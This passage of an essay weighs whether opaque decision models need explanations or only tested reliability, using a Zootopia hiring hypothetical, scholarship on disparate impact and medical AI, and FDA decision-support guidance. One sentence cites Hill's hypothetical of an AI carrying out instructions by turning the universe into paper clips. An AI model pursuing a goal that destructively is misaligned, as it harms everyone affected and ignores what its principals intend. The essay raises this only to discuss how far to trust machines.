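|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The scores are right on average, since the two officers who scored 100 have an average index of 100, and the two who scored 150 have an average of 150. But anyone who knew only what each officer ate could have made the same predictions. Using the model with a threshold of 120 would mean hiring Bert and rejecting Charles, although Charles is the better officer.

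A department that announced it would hire only carnivores would break the law, even if diet predicted performance well. The model may be doing the same thing indirectly, by using songs and addresses to fill in the column that Clawhauser deleted. A model that gave 150 to everyone from Bert's and Denise's neighbourhoods and 100 to everyone else would produce exactly these scores. It may instead have found traits that make for good police work and happen to be more common among carnivores, and nobody in the case knows which explanation is true.

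The lower courts ruled for the department because the scores correlated with job performance and the herbivores' lawyers could not offer a better model. The fictional supreme court reverses, holding that once plaintiffs have shown a disparate impact, the employer must show that the scores explain job performance as well as correlate with it. In effect, the court presumes that a model nobody can explain has learned which applicants are herbivores.

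The case goes back to the trial court so that the department can try to explain the connection between the song and the job. It might produce evidence that up-tempo songs motivate officers to exercise, which helps them catch criminals. Motivation would then be the hidden variable behind the connection. Or officers who are already motivated may prefer up-tempo songs, in which case the department might do better to measure motivation directly.

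This goes further than the plausible-link requirement, because a believable story about the songs would also need evidence. It is less clear how firm the demand is. The opinion says such a showing is not "absolutely required", but it also rejects federal guidelines that let employers validate a hiring procedure by statistics alone, and it refuses to accept an incomprehensible model as a business necessity.

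### Kim's version

Kim would make the employer prove that its model is statistically valid and that the relationships it uses are substantively meaningful. Showing validity would mean proving that errors, unrepresentative samples and poor modelling choices had not biased the results. Applicants could hardly prove such bias themselves, because they would have to trace how a developer gathered hundreds of thousands of pieces of information, and the developer would probably claim that the data were proprietary.

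People need to know what a model is measuring to judge whether a relationship it finds is meaningful. Kim mentions a reported correlation between "liking" curly fries on Facebook and high intelligence, which she thinks is probably spurious. People who can understand a model can at least argue about whether its factors should count against anyone. When a model that nobody can understand disadvantages a protected group, Kim would not let the employer defend it with statistics alone.

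She also wants developers to keep data on race and sex, because without them it is hard or impossible to check whether a model disadvantages a group. Clawhauser instead deleted species from his data, which may not have stopped his model from inferring it and could only make such an inference harder to detect.

In one respect, Kim would be more lenient than current law. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), black employees had passed a written promotion exam at a much lower rate than white employees. The employer compensated at a later stage and ended up promoting 22.9 percent of the black employees who had taken the exam and 13.5 percent of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this result was not a defense of the exam. Kim would allow that defense for algorithms, so an employer could use an unexplained model that disadvantaged a group if the process as a whole did not. She thinks this would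 encourage employers to check their models for bias.

Other scholars doubt that algorithms need new rules. Selmi (2022) argues that disparate impact law is already adequate to review algorithms, including black boxes, and that algorithms are likely to discriminate less than human decision-makers. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, cite Pauline Kim's 2017 article as part of a consensus that existing civil rights law cannot keep up with algorithms, and write that this consensus "has it backwards".

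### A right to reasonable inferences

European scholars have proposed a duty to justify inferences whether or not they discriminate. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people some control over the data organizations collect about them, but very little over what organizations conclude from it. Someone can have a wrong address corrected, for example, but the European Court of Justice has held that this right does not extend to the content of opinions and assessments.

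The proposed right would cover an inference that invades privacy or damages a person's reputation. It would also cover one that is hard to verify but that someone uses for an important decision, such as a prediction that a woman named Jade will default on a loan within five years. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, the data controller (the organization that decides how and why to use the data) would have to show three things:

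- The data are an acceptable basis for the inference.
- The inference is relevant to the decision and acceptable for that purpose.
- The data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The controller would also have to disclose how far it relied on proxies for sensitive traits, and any counterintuitive relationships it used, such as one between how people click on a website and whether they will repay a loan. A German law on credit scoring, no longer in force, had some similar requirements.

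A lender may not have to explain why clicking and repayment go together. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite official guidance that warns against over-reliance on correlations, but they ask the controller to establish relevance, and a lender might claim that a strong, stable correlation makes clicking relevant enough. They do reject the defence that people have come to expect a practice, pointing out that a practice can be normal without being justifiable.

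Jade could then contest the prediction, for instance by arguing that the lender had used irrelevant data or left something out. The lender would still make the final decision, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want to preserve the freedom of private organizations to judge people as they see fit. Jade's position is weaker than that of the herbivores in Zootopia, who win if the department cannot explain its model.

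### The unknown third variable

Selbst and Barocas object that Grimmelmann and Westreich overlook the possibility that musical taste predicts performance because some trait nobody has thought of affects both, which would leave an employer unable to say why the prediction works. If motivation does connect songs with good police work, it did so before anyone suggested it. A rule that presumes discrimination until the employer names the trait uses the ability to tell a story as a proxy for the legitimacy of the decision, and that ability depends partly on imagination and luck.

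They also question how often a model would rely on class membership alone. A learning program uses whatever predicts best. It would rely on diet only if diet accounted for all the differences in performance, or for more of them than the facts in the files did. In Zootopia, diet does not account for all of them, since Amy and Charles eat the same food and are 100 points apart. If the files had contained a fact that distinguished them, the program could have used it to predict better and rely less on diet. So the apparent conflict between accuracy and fairness might be a sign that the model is not very good. Selbst and Barocas call richer data the "easy fix", which seems optimistic, because an employer may not know which facts to collect.

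Selbst and Barocas object more broadly that people who ask for an explanation rely on intuition to judge it. Intuition works well in the best-known examples. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk had learned something true about past patients, because people with asthma went to hospital sooner and received more intensive treatment. Doctors could see at once that it would be dangerous to treat asthma as protective. But suppose the model had relied on skin cancer instead. They say it would be wrong just to dismiss the finding, yet even an expert would be unable to explain it.

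Any rule based on intuition needs a default for relationships that people can't judge to be right or wrong. The computer scientists who found the asthma problem wanted models simple enough for experts to inspect, so that experts could remove relationships that were obviously wrong and keep those that were only strange. Grimmelmann and Westreich would remove a relationship with a disparate impact unless someone can see that it is right, and so would Kim, as Selbst and Barocas read her.

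Both defaults lead to the same result for asthma, which experts would reject, and for running speed, which obviously helps a police officer catch criminals. They lead to different results for songs and skin cancer. The choice of default therefore matters when intuition cannot settle a case. Such cases include those where machine learning has most to offer, since people do not need a computer to find patterns they already expect.

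Replacing the story with proof of causation would help less than it seems. Proof would show why the relationship holds, but a cause can be as strange as any correlation, and knowing the cause may not settle whether an employer should use it. If researchers proved that a particular song made officers better at their work, an applicant might still think it ridiculous to lose a job for preferring another.

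Courts have said that an employment test must have a "manifest relationship" to the job, a phrase people often rely on. Selbst and Barocas also point out that a model as a whole can meet this standard if it reliably predicts something that clearly matters for the job, even if none of its inputs has an obvious connection with the work. Anyone who wants a connection for each input is asking for more than the standard requires and has to defend that demand separately.

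### Who should bear the cost of not knowing

Defenders of the presumption can reply that somebody has to bear the risk that an unexplained model is discriminating. If the law requires proof of discrimination, rejected applicants bear that risk, although they have never seen the model and gain nothing from it. The employer chose the model, profits from it, and has the data needed to investigate it. In the Zootopia opinion, the department may keep its trade secrets, but if it does, it cannot rely on the model's accuracy to excuse the impact. The employer also gains nothing by remaining ignorant, because the presumption applies whether or not the employer knows how the model works.

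The presumption is also rebuttable and fairly narrow. Grimmelmann and Westreich impose it only when an employer uses an algorithmically derived model that has a disparate impact. They would let an employer use a strange predictor, such as an applicant's browser, if no protected group suffered disproportionately. Disparate impact gives the court some reason for suspicion beyond the strangeness of the predictor. These limits answer much of the objection, though an honest employer could still lose a useful model because nobody found the right explanation in time.

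The department might be able to rebut the presumption without an explanation, by comparing scores with performance among herbivores alone. In the table, the model fails this test, because Amy and Charles have the same score. If Charles had scored 140 and Amy 60, the difference could not be due to diet, so the model would have to be using a third variable, even if nobody could identify it.

This test has limits. The model might be ranking elephants above rabbits, which would be another kind of species discrimination. To check for that, the department would have to repeat the comparison within each species, and it might not have enough officers. The model might also be using diet in addition to the unknown variable. Still, the test addresses the suspicion that the model has learned only diet, and does so more directly than a theory about pop songs would. The opinion calls for an explanation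 "beyond purely statistical proof", but it is unclear why this suspicion requires one.

### Records instead of stories

Selbst and Barocas would rather ask why a model's rules are what they are, and look for the answer in its developers' decisions. They think developers should record their goals and constraints, how these affected the model, and how its output would affect the final decision. Developers could publish the record as an impact assessment, or keep it private until, say, a court ordered them to disclose it.

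A lender that wants to avoid losses may train its credit-scoring model to predict who will default. One that wants the highest profit may instead predict the expected profit from each applicant. One that wants to reach people whom other lenders overlook may also predict default, but spend more on finding data about those people. Someone who sees only the finished model may not learn which alternatives the developers considered, or that they rejected one because it cost too much.

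The record should also cover what happens after the model produces a score. One lender might automatically reject anyone with more than a 50 percent predicted chance of default, while a credit union might ask a loan officer to review everyone between 40 and 60 percent. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people who would accept an excessive interest rate. Selbst and Barocas give a real example from Chicago, where the police had a list of the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city sought funding for the project by saying it would offer those people social services, but in the end it only targeted them for surveillance, which nobody could have discovered by examining the formula.

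The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody decided that it was fit for its purpose and other people can examine that decision. He compares software with aircraft. An aircraft designer might require that a pilot's control always produce a certain movement, and so install several actuators in case one fails. Reviewers can read these requirements and the tests for them even if they cannot follow the finished mechanism. Kroll says that if the people in charge applied a learning program to some data without considering what it should capture, they chose to make the system inscrutable, and that they have committed malpractice if it proves inadequate and does harm.

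Kroll distrusts explanations of individual outputs, which he says can become "just-so" stories that make a wrong idea believable. But his own example shows that reviewers need intuition too. A lender's model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and are therefore more creditworthy. He thinks a review should reject the model because borrowers could manipulate it and nice clothes do not create creditworthiness. Reviewers can test whether people manipulate a score, but the second reason is a judgment about cause, which they can make because they already know a good deal about clothes and money. If the input were a Gazelle song, they would lack that kind of knowledge and be as puzzled as the court.

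In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg compares building an automated decision tool with making a regulation. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, give reasons for it and consider the public's comments. Strandburg argues that the law requires officials to give reasons precisely because human minds are black boxes, and that it has never required them to report everything that went on in their heads. This is her answer to people who sometimes defend inscrutable models by saying that human minds are inscrutable too.

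An agency can explain much about a tool without tracing how it combines its inputs. Suppose a judge wants to know whether a defendant would commit a serious crime if released before trial. The available data may record only arrests for any crime, which Strandburg calls a loose and biased substitute. If the agency discloses that it trained the tool on arrests, the public can object to that choice without understanding the model.

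But she does not think examining the data, inputs and test results is equivalent to examining a rule's logic. People who can read a rule can imagine unusual cases in which it would go wrong, and change it before anyone applies it. They cannot do this with an inscrutable model, and tests will not reveal problems with kinds of cases missing from the data.

Zootopia shows how much can be missing from good records. Clawhauser could document his data, his choice of index and his threshold, and the courts in the story found nothing wrong with any of them. His records might also show whether he looked for a fairer model once he saw that the department was hiring almost no herbivores. But they would not show whether the model had learned anything except diet, which is what the herbivores want to know.

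Charles would learn even less about himself from them. He could find out that the department had built the model carefully and that its scores were right on average, but neither he nor his interviewer would know why he received 100 points or which of his qualities the model had left out.

Whether this matters to the interviewer depends on what the department allows her to do. Strandburg points out that officials can apply a legal blood alcohol limit for drivers without understanding why it is set at that level, because they have no discretion to depart from it. But a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence cannot sensibly decide whether to without knowing the basis for the recommendation. If the department tells the interviewer to follow the score, she will have to reject Charles however much he impresses her, but if it lets her overrule the score, she will have to guess when to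 do so.

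## The case for accepting an unexplained inference that has been tested

The interviewer in Zootopia has to guess because nobody has counted how often interviewers who overrule a score are right. The department cannot count this while it turns away everyone with a low score, because it never sees those applicants at work. Doctors, by contrast, can often check their judgments. A doctor who suspects that a mole is cancerous can remove it and send it to a laboratory, and the result shows whether she was right.

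People who think tested reliability is enough tend to argue from medicine, where such checks are common.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London gave both examples in a 2019 argument that *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) summarizes and then opposes. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) adds paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. The paper argues that this trust rests on clinical trials and on the institutions that oversee them. If people believed that the agency approving a drug did not care about safety, its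 approval would not reassure them.

Plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. These people developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

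Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and about half of those that reach the last stage of testing before approval fail there. Most of the failed drugs presumably had a believable mechanism, or no company would have paid to develop them. These failure rates suggest that a believable mechanism is weak evidence that a drug works until someone tests it. It may still be better than no evidence, since drugs chosen at random would probably fail even more often.

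Defenders of the plausible-link requirement can accept all this, because they may ask for a test as well as a link. Aspirin is a harder example for them. Decades of experience showed that it relieved pain and only the link was missing, so a doctor who insisted on a link would have left her patients in pain.

London's main objection to requiring explanations is that it harms patients when it rules out a more accurate model. Suppose an opaque model detects 95 of every 100 cancers, while the best model that a doctor can follow detects 90. For every 1,000 cancers, doctors using the simpler model will miss 50 more. London wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some benefit to make up for the risk. Hatherley and his co-authors doubt that developers always have to choose between accuracy and simplicity, but London's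 objection still applies where they do.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while many models change as they receive new data. They add that how an algorithm works depends on us and is not a fact of nature, as it is with aspirin. A developer can sometimes make a model easier to understand by designing it differently, which no chemist could have done with aspirin, so she has to defend her choice in a way that the chemist does not.

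### What a story adds to a known record

The central argument concerns probability. Suppose a model labels a patient's mole malignant, and in tests on patients like her, 90 of every 100 such labels were correct. Her doctor then thinks of a believable reason for the label, such as the mole's uneven border. If he could have thought of a reason just as easily for the ten wrong labels, he should remain 90 percent confident. In symbols:

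P(C | O, K, S) = P(C | O, K)

Suppose a doctor has a model's output and knows how often such outputs are right in cases like this one. Learning that someone can tell a plausible story connecting the inputs with the conclusion should not then change his estimate of how likely the conclusion is to be correct.

The equation fails if the doctor can think of reasons more easily for correct labels than for wrong ones. Suppose he can think of a reason for 80 of the 100 labels, and 76 of those are correct. Of the 20 he can't explain, 14 are correct. The labels he can explain are then right 95 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the others.

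Someone who relies on testing can accept this too. The doctor's sense of what is plausible would be another instrument with a measured record, and the cases "like this one" would be the labels he could explain. But somebody would have to count how often those labels were right. People easily explained why Firefox users stay in their jobs, and they could have explained the opposite finding just as easily, so nobody should assume that a finding is more likely to be true because people can explain it.

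The argument also depends on knowing that the new case resembles the tested ones, and an explanation can help when nobody is sure of this. For example, a judge may accept a drug dog's alerts in general but doubt one given on a hot day. Véliz and her co-authors describe a model that reliably judges how serious a patient's cancer is. In doubtful cases, it treats living in a certain postal district as a sign of serious disease, which is right because the district contains a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the model still overestimates the danger to patients who live there.

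A doctor who knew only the model's record would have no reason to stop trusting the model. She could work out that the record might no longer apply only if she knew both that the model used the postal district and that the district mattered because of the factory.

Continued testing of the model works well when mistakes come to light, but Véliz and colleagues point out that overtreatment is hard to detect. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have done any harm, the patient recovers and the operation looks like a success. They argue that only a randomized trial can reveal the problem. Chance would decide which patients' doctors followed the model, and the researchers would find that the extra operations had not helped anyone.

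A model's test record may not cover a new use. One pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, which was correct for patients with asthma who received the usual intensive care. But a hospital using the model to decide whom to send home would need to know who would die without that care, and nobody had tested the model on that question.

A strict believer in testing could therefore forbid this use without asking for an explanation. But hospitals do not always notice that they have changed the question. Here, the doctors could see the danger as soon as they saw how the model treated asthma. A trial would also have revealed it, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home. Looking for a plausible link before exposing patients to a trial at least takes little effort.

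### How far a record extends

Developers usually train a model on cases whose outcomes they know and then test it on others that they held back. A good result shows that the model has done more than memorize its training data. But if all the cases came from one hospital, the result is weak evidence of how well the model will work for patients elsewhere, and a good average can hide poor results for some of the patients tested.

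A model's average accuracy can conceal poor performance on a small group. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, reports that an algorithm outperformed dermatologists at classifying moles but did poorly on patients with dark skin. If 95 of every 100 people in a test had light skin, and a model classified moles correctly for 92 percent of them but for only 52 percent of the others, its overall accuracy would still be 90 percent.

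Explaining individual labels might not have exposed the weakness. Robbins points out that the algorithm does not use skin colour as a reason for calling a mole malignant. It is worse at judging moles on dark skin. Testers can correct the misleading test by reporting the results for each group separately, which would show the difference.

A system's reliability can also differ from one hospital to another. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. They favour relying on tested algorithms, but the example means that a hospital has to test the system on its own patients rather than rely on another hospital's results, and test it again when its patients or treatments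 change.

Even a reliable tool may not help the people who use it. Robbins describes Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if it detects signs of cardiac arrest. On average, it did so 30 seconds faster than human operators, and it was 93 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for the operators. Robbins thinks it cannot do harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without the program. But he acknowledges a colleague's worry that operators might come to assume nothing is wrong unless the program warns them. They could then miss cases they would once have caught, and a comparison between the program and unaided operators would not show this.

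Hatherley and colleagues argue that diagnostic accuracy does not guarantee that patients do better, because that depends on what doctors do with the diagnosis. They cite interviews in which some medical practitioners wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine themselves. If doctors distrust a model they cannot follow, they may ignore it when it is right, so a less accurate model that they understand might save more lives.

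This is a good objection to judging a tool by its accuracy alone, but a weaker one to judging it by tests. Researchers could randomly assign some clinics to use the opaque model and others the simpler one, then count how many patients recover in each group. If the simpler model did better, anyone who believes in testing would have to prefer it. But until someone runs the trial, neither side can claim that the result supports it, and Hatherley and his co-authors say only that the simpler model may do better in some cases.

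### Believing a result and acting on it

Since no single test can cover every question about a tool, Durán and Jongsma look for several kinds of evidence. They defend computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in believing a program's result if the program produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe a dose is right because the program is reliable, even though they cannot trace the calculation.

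Durán and another colleague had developed the theory for computer simulations. It uses four signs of reliability. Developers can compare a program's solutions with known solutions and its output with experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects the important features of the model or only a poor simplification in it. They can look at how earlier programs of the same sort succeeded or failed, and ask experts to judge the program. Durán and Jongsma rely most on expert judgment when they apply the theory to medicine. This may make plausibility a test again, because an expert judging a medical program will probably ask whether its results make sense.

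They also argue that explaining an opaque algorithm only shifts the need for trust to whatever produces the explanation. Suppose a hospital uses a second program to explain how the first read a scan, and the second program produces a coloured map of the areas that mattered. The doctor finds the map convincing, but she understands the second program no better than the first, and it may have left out important variables. She could ask for an explanation of the second program, but then she would have to trust whatever produced that.

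The argument shows that an explanation needs testing as much as a diagnosis does, but it leaves open that some explanations could pass. Somebody could change the areas the map highlights and see whether the diagnosis changes, just as one could change the browser in an applicant's record. Durán and Jongsma themselves list transparency as a further sign of reliability. Véliz and her co-authors noticed that the two say in one place that reliability does not require transparency, and in another that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient".

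Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a doctor who is justified in believing a result may always act on it. They imagine an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. If it reports an increased risk, some doctors will give antibiotics immediately as a precaution. Others will wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the prediction, and knowing that the algorithm is reliable does not show which group is right.

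The plausible-link requirement is a rule about acting, so a theory of when to believe a result cannot refute it. But in this example, the doctors still need to judge the risks and side effects with the baby's parents, and they would need to do so even if everyone understood exactly how the algorithm had reached its prediction. Anyone defending the requirement here would have to say what else a plausible link would contribute.

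### The standard for people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People often act on hunches, and the reasons they give afterwards may not match the process that led to the decision. Few patients ask a doctor to prove that her stated reasons were her real ones. If we let doctors and judges decide without such proof, we should not ask more of a machine.

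The philosopher John Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* treats human beings, like deep neural networks, as systems too complex for anyone to trace from input to output. We still explain people's actions by what they believed and wanted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of interpreting behaviour the intentional stance, and also applies it to chess computers. A player who assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules can predict its moves far more easily than one who tries to follow its circuits.

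Zerilli argues that an explanation of this kind is often enough to decide whether an automated decision is justified, provided that it also fits how the system behaves. A bank might say that its system refused a loan because it judged the applicant's debts too large for his income. This explanation need not describe the actual calculation, but the bank would have to withdraw it if the system also refused people with small debts and good incomes.

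This is a demand for some explanation, so it only partly supports people who would accept a record alone. An appeal to consistency can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who learns how unreliable people's stated reasons are might conclude that we should check human decisions more carefully, as the court did when it counted the results of New York's stops.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this makes them equally safe to rely on. Human minds developed slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are much the same from one person to another. AI systems change quickly, and their developers build them from different data and for different purposes. In his most extreme example, an AI system might carry out its instructions by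 turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. He also worries that a system trained on people's prejudices may develop new forms of them that are harder to recognize.

Hill's objection affects how far to trust a track record. Someone who has worked with doctors knows roughly how they go wrong, and when a tired or inexperienced one needs watching. Nobody has such experience with a new model, so its good results on familiar cases provide less assurance about unfamiliar ones. But a hospital can test a model on 100,000 old cases before using it on patients, which it could never do with a doctor. That would reveal common mistakes better than any interview, though it might still miss the rare and bizarre kind that Hill fears most.

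### Reasons for the decision

Robbins thinks the need for an explanation depends on whether a particular action could do harm, and that the debate has wrongly attached it to the machine itself. He demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother, but he is content with a shrug when she suddenly starts to dance. It would be silly to require that children be explainable in general, and he thinks the same holds for machines.

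He would therefore let an opaque algorithm classify moles. Doctors classify them by sight and find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like, so nobody requires them to explain. He adds, correctly, that a "malignant" label leads only to a biopsy, but a wrong "harmless" label may leave a cancer untreated. The case for accepting the algorithm's "harmless" labels therefore depends on whether it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do.

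Robbins thinks that decisions such as refusing a loan or sentencing a criminal do require reasons, and concludes that nobody should use machine learning for them, even if the model is well tested. On this view, the Contraband Detector would be unacceptable however accurate it became, because a search can do serious harm.

He doesn't think explainable AI could justify these uses. To check a model's reasons, a person must already know which reasons are acceptable, and a programmer could then write those reasons into an ordinary program without machine learning. He compares this to the trap in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*.

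The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A lender may know that income and debt are acceptable reasons for refusing a loan, and that height and race are not, without knowing how to weigh or combine the acceptable ones. The lender could withhold the unacceptable inputs and use machine learning to work this out. Robbins also allows that a model might reveal a consideration nobody had thought of, such as an eye colour associated with a disease. He would have researchers test the connection and then write it into an ordinary program. That is possible for a single colour but may not be for a pattern involving thousands of measurements.

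Babic and colleagues sympathize with Robbins but propose a requirement that an opaque model could meet. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which justifies the action. An explanation of a decision should provide the motivating reason, and they doubt that current methods can do this for an opaque model. A justification needs only a normative reason. They compare assessing a justification to the work of an American appeals court, where a judge asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, but does not try to discover the trial judge's true motives.

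They conclude that people can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it. A model can be justifiable because its use distributes expected benefits and harms in an ethically acceptable way. If a hospital used an opaque model to allocate donated organs, for example, it would have to give morally persuasive reasons for the resulting pattern, including who waits longest and who dies waiting. It would not have to explain how the model ranked each patient.

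One of their own examples raises a difficulty. They imagine a method of allocating organs that is simple, transparent and otherwise fair, but lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a method does not always increase trust, since anyone who understood this one would trust it less. But that distrust would be justified, and people would know of the problem because they had seen the rule. If the same rule were hidden in an opaque model, the overall allocation would look almost perfectly fair. To find the problem, someone would have to think of comparing patients by the cars they drive, which few hospitals record.

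### What accuracy leaves open

Some worries about medical predictions have little to do with reliability or explanation. Babic and his co-authors consider a model, based loosely on a real one, that predicts when a patient will die. Even if the prediction is accurate and a doctor can explain it, the patient may not want to know, and whether to tell her depends on her dignity and autonomy.

A good test record can hide a choice that the patient ought to make. Véliz and her co-authors imagine an algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy. Its recommendation may depend on a judgment about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither the patient nor her doctor can tell what that judgment was. If researchers tested the algorithm by how long patients lived, it could have an excellent record and still be wrong for someone who cared more about avoiding pain.

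Durán and Jongsma discuss a similar worry and blame the lack of choice rather than the opacity of the algorithm. They propose that the system rank several suitable treatments, and that either it or the doctor describe the risks and side effects of each. This would help, but any ranking has to put something first, and the patient should at least know whether that is survival or comfort. Her doctor can find that out from the people who built the system, without tracing how it computed the order.

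Responsibility is another concern. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors answer for their use of MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how a scanner works. A doctor can likewise answer for choosing a well-tested model and using it on a suitable patient. But if the model is wrong about that patient, the only reason she can offer is the model's record. The patient then has no more to dispute than Lyra had when the supervisor told her that the detector was usually right.

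How much a missing explanation matters depends partly on whether a person still makes the decision. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A doctor who makes the final decision can refuse to follow a model, and she will sometimes need to. She cannot tell when from the model's overall record, because it includes all the easy cases in which she would have agreed with it anyway. It would be more useful to know who was right when the doctor and the model disagreed.

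## What courts and regulators require at present

Under American law, a program that advises doctors may escape regulation as a medical device if the doctor can check its advice, but generally not if she has to take it on trust. Other rules require lenders to give reasons to the people they refuse, or require insurers to tell a regulator why a fact about a customer should affect the price. None of the rules in the table requires proof of a cause.

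| Decision | Who must show what, and to whom | What the rule asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Software that advises doctors (US), if it is to escape device regulation | The developer shows the doctor the inputs, the data, the test results and the main variables | The inputs that mattered, and a test record |
| Refusing credit (US) | The lender gives the applicant its main reasons | The inputs that mattered |
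| Automated decisions about a person (EU) | The organization explains to that person how it used her data | The inputs that mattered, and how |
| Expert evidence in federal court (US) | The party offering it shows the judge that the method is sound | Reliability |
| Bank models (US guidance, 2011 to April 2026) | The bank's reviewers test the model, and experts may check that its results make sense | Reliability, with some intuition |
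| Car and home insurance prices (US states) | The insurer tells the regulator why each input should raise or lower claims | A suspected link in the world |

### Software that a doctor can check

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software for doctors from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency decides which programs qualify for this exclusion. The guidance isn't binding, but developers can use it to see which programs the agency intends to regulate.

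A program has to meet four conditions. It may not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from the kind of medical information that doctors discuss with one another or with patients. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing her judgment. It must also let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on the program.

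To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers tell the doctor in plain language what the program is for, which inputs it uses, how they built it, what data they used and how well it did in tests. The program should also show her the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not its workings are a trade secret.

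One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, and lists possible next steps. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and provide a summary of its performance. It still fails the FDA's requirement because the doctor does not know which facts the program takes from the record or which variables most influenced the recommendation. She also does not know whether the developers tested it on separate cases, or whether those cases resembled her own patients.

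One program that meets the requirement uses the age and average daily steps of patients with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options, such as an office visit or a scan. The doctor sees a patient's steps over time beside those of similar patients, and a warning if many days are missing. The developer does not have to explain why a patient who walks less may be getting worse, because the doctor already knows that. She does need the developer to tell her that the program counts steps.

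When the FDA decides whether to regulate a program, it considers whether "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks, clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, support the relevance of the program's inputs. It does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a standard blood test. If the developer adds genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established, the program becomes a device that the agency will regulate. A model that used skin cancer to predict deaths from pneumonia would presumably lose the exemption, even if it were easy to interpret.

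Some programs cannot qualify for the exemption, whatever explanation they provide. A program that judges from a picture whether a mole is malignant is always a device, because it analyses a medical image. A program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also always a device, because the doctor has to act before she can review the basis for the alarm. The FDA is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and says it increases when people have to act urgently.

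A program that fails the test can still reach patients. The developer of the mammogram program can add the missing information, or accept that the program is a device and meet the FDA's requirements on safety and effectiveness. The law therefore treats an explanation to the doctor and review by the FDA as alternatives. This is a sensible compromise between people who want to see the basis for a conclusion and people who want it tested, although a doctor who uses an approved device may still have to decide when to overrule it.

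A weakness in the guidance is that the FDA does not say how developers should find out which variables influenced a recommendation. This is easy with a list of published guidelines, but with an inscrutable model the developer may need a post hoc explanation, and the doctor could not check whether it was faithful to the model. The agency says that some developers may need to run usability tests, but those would only show whether doctors understand the explanation, which could still be false.

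The 2026 guidance is also more permissive than the 2022 version. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* (2026), a comparison of the two by the consultancy Hardian Health, reports that the FDA has relaxed its position on programs that give a single recommendation. The FDA still treats a specific instruction as a reason to regulate, but it does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Its example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

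The National Law Review (2026) adds that the FDA removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition, and urgency now counts mainly under the fourth. These changes make the doctor's ability to review the basis for a recommendation more important. A doctor who is given one drug instead of a list of five can prescribe it without having to think about which to choose.

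### Reasons for the person refused

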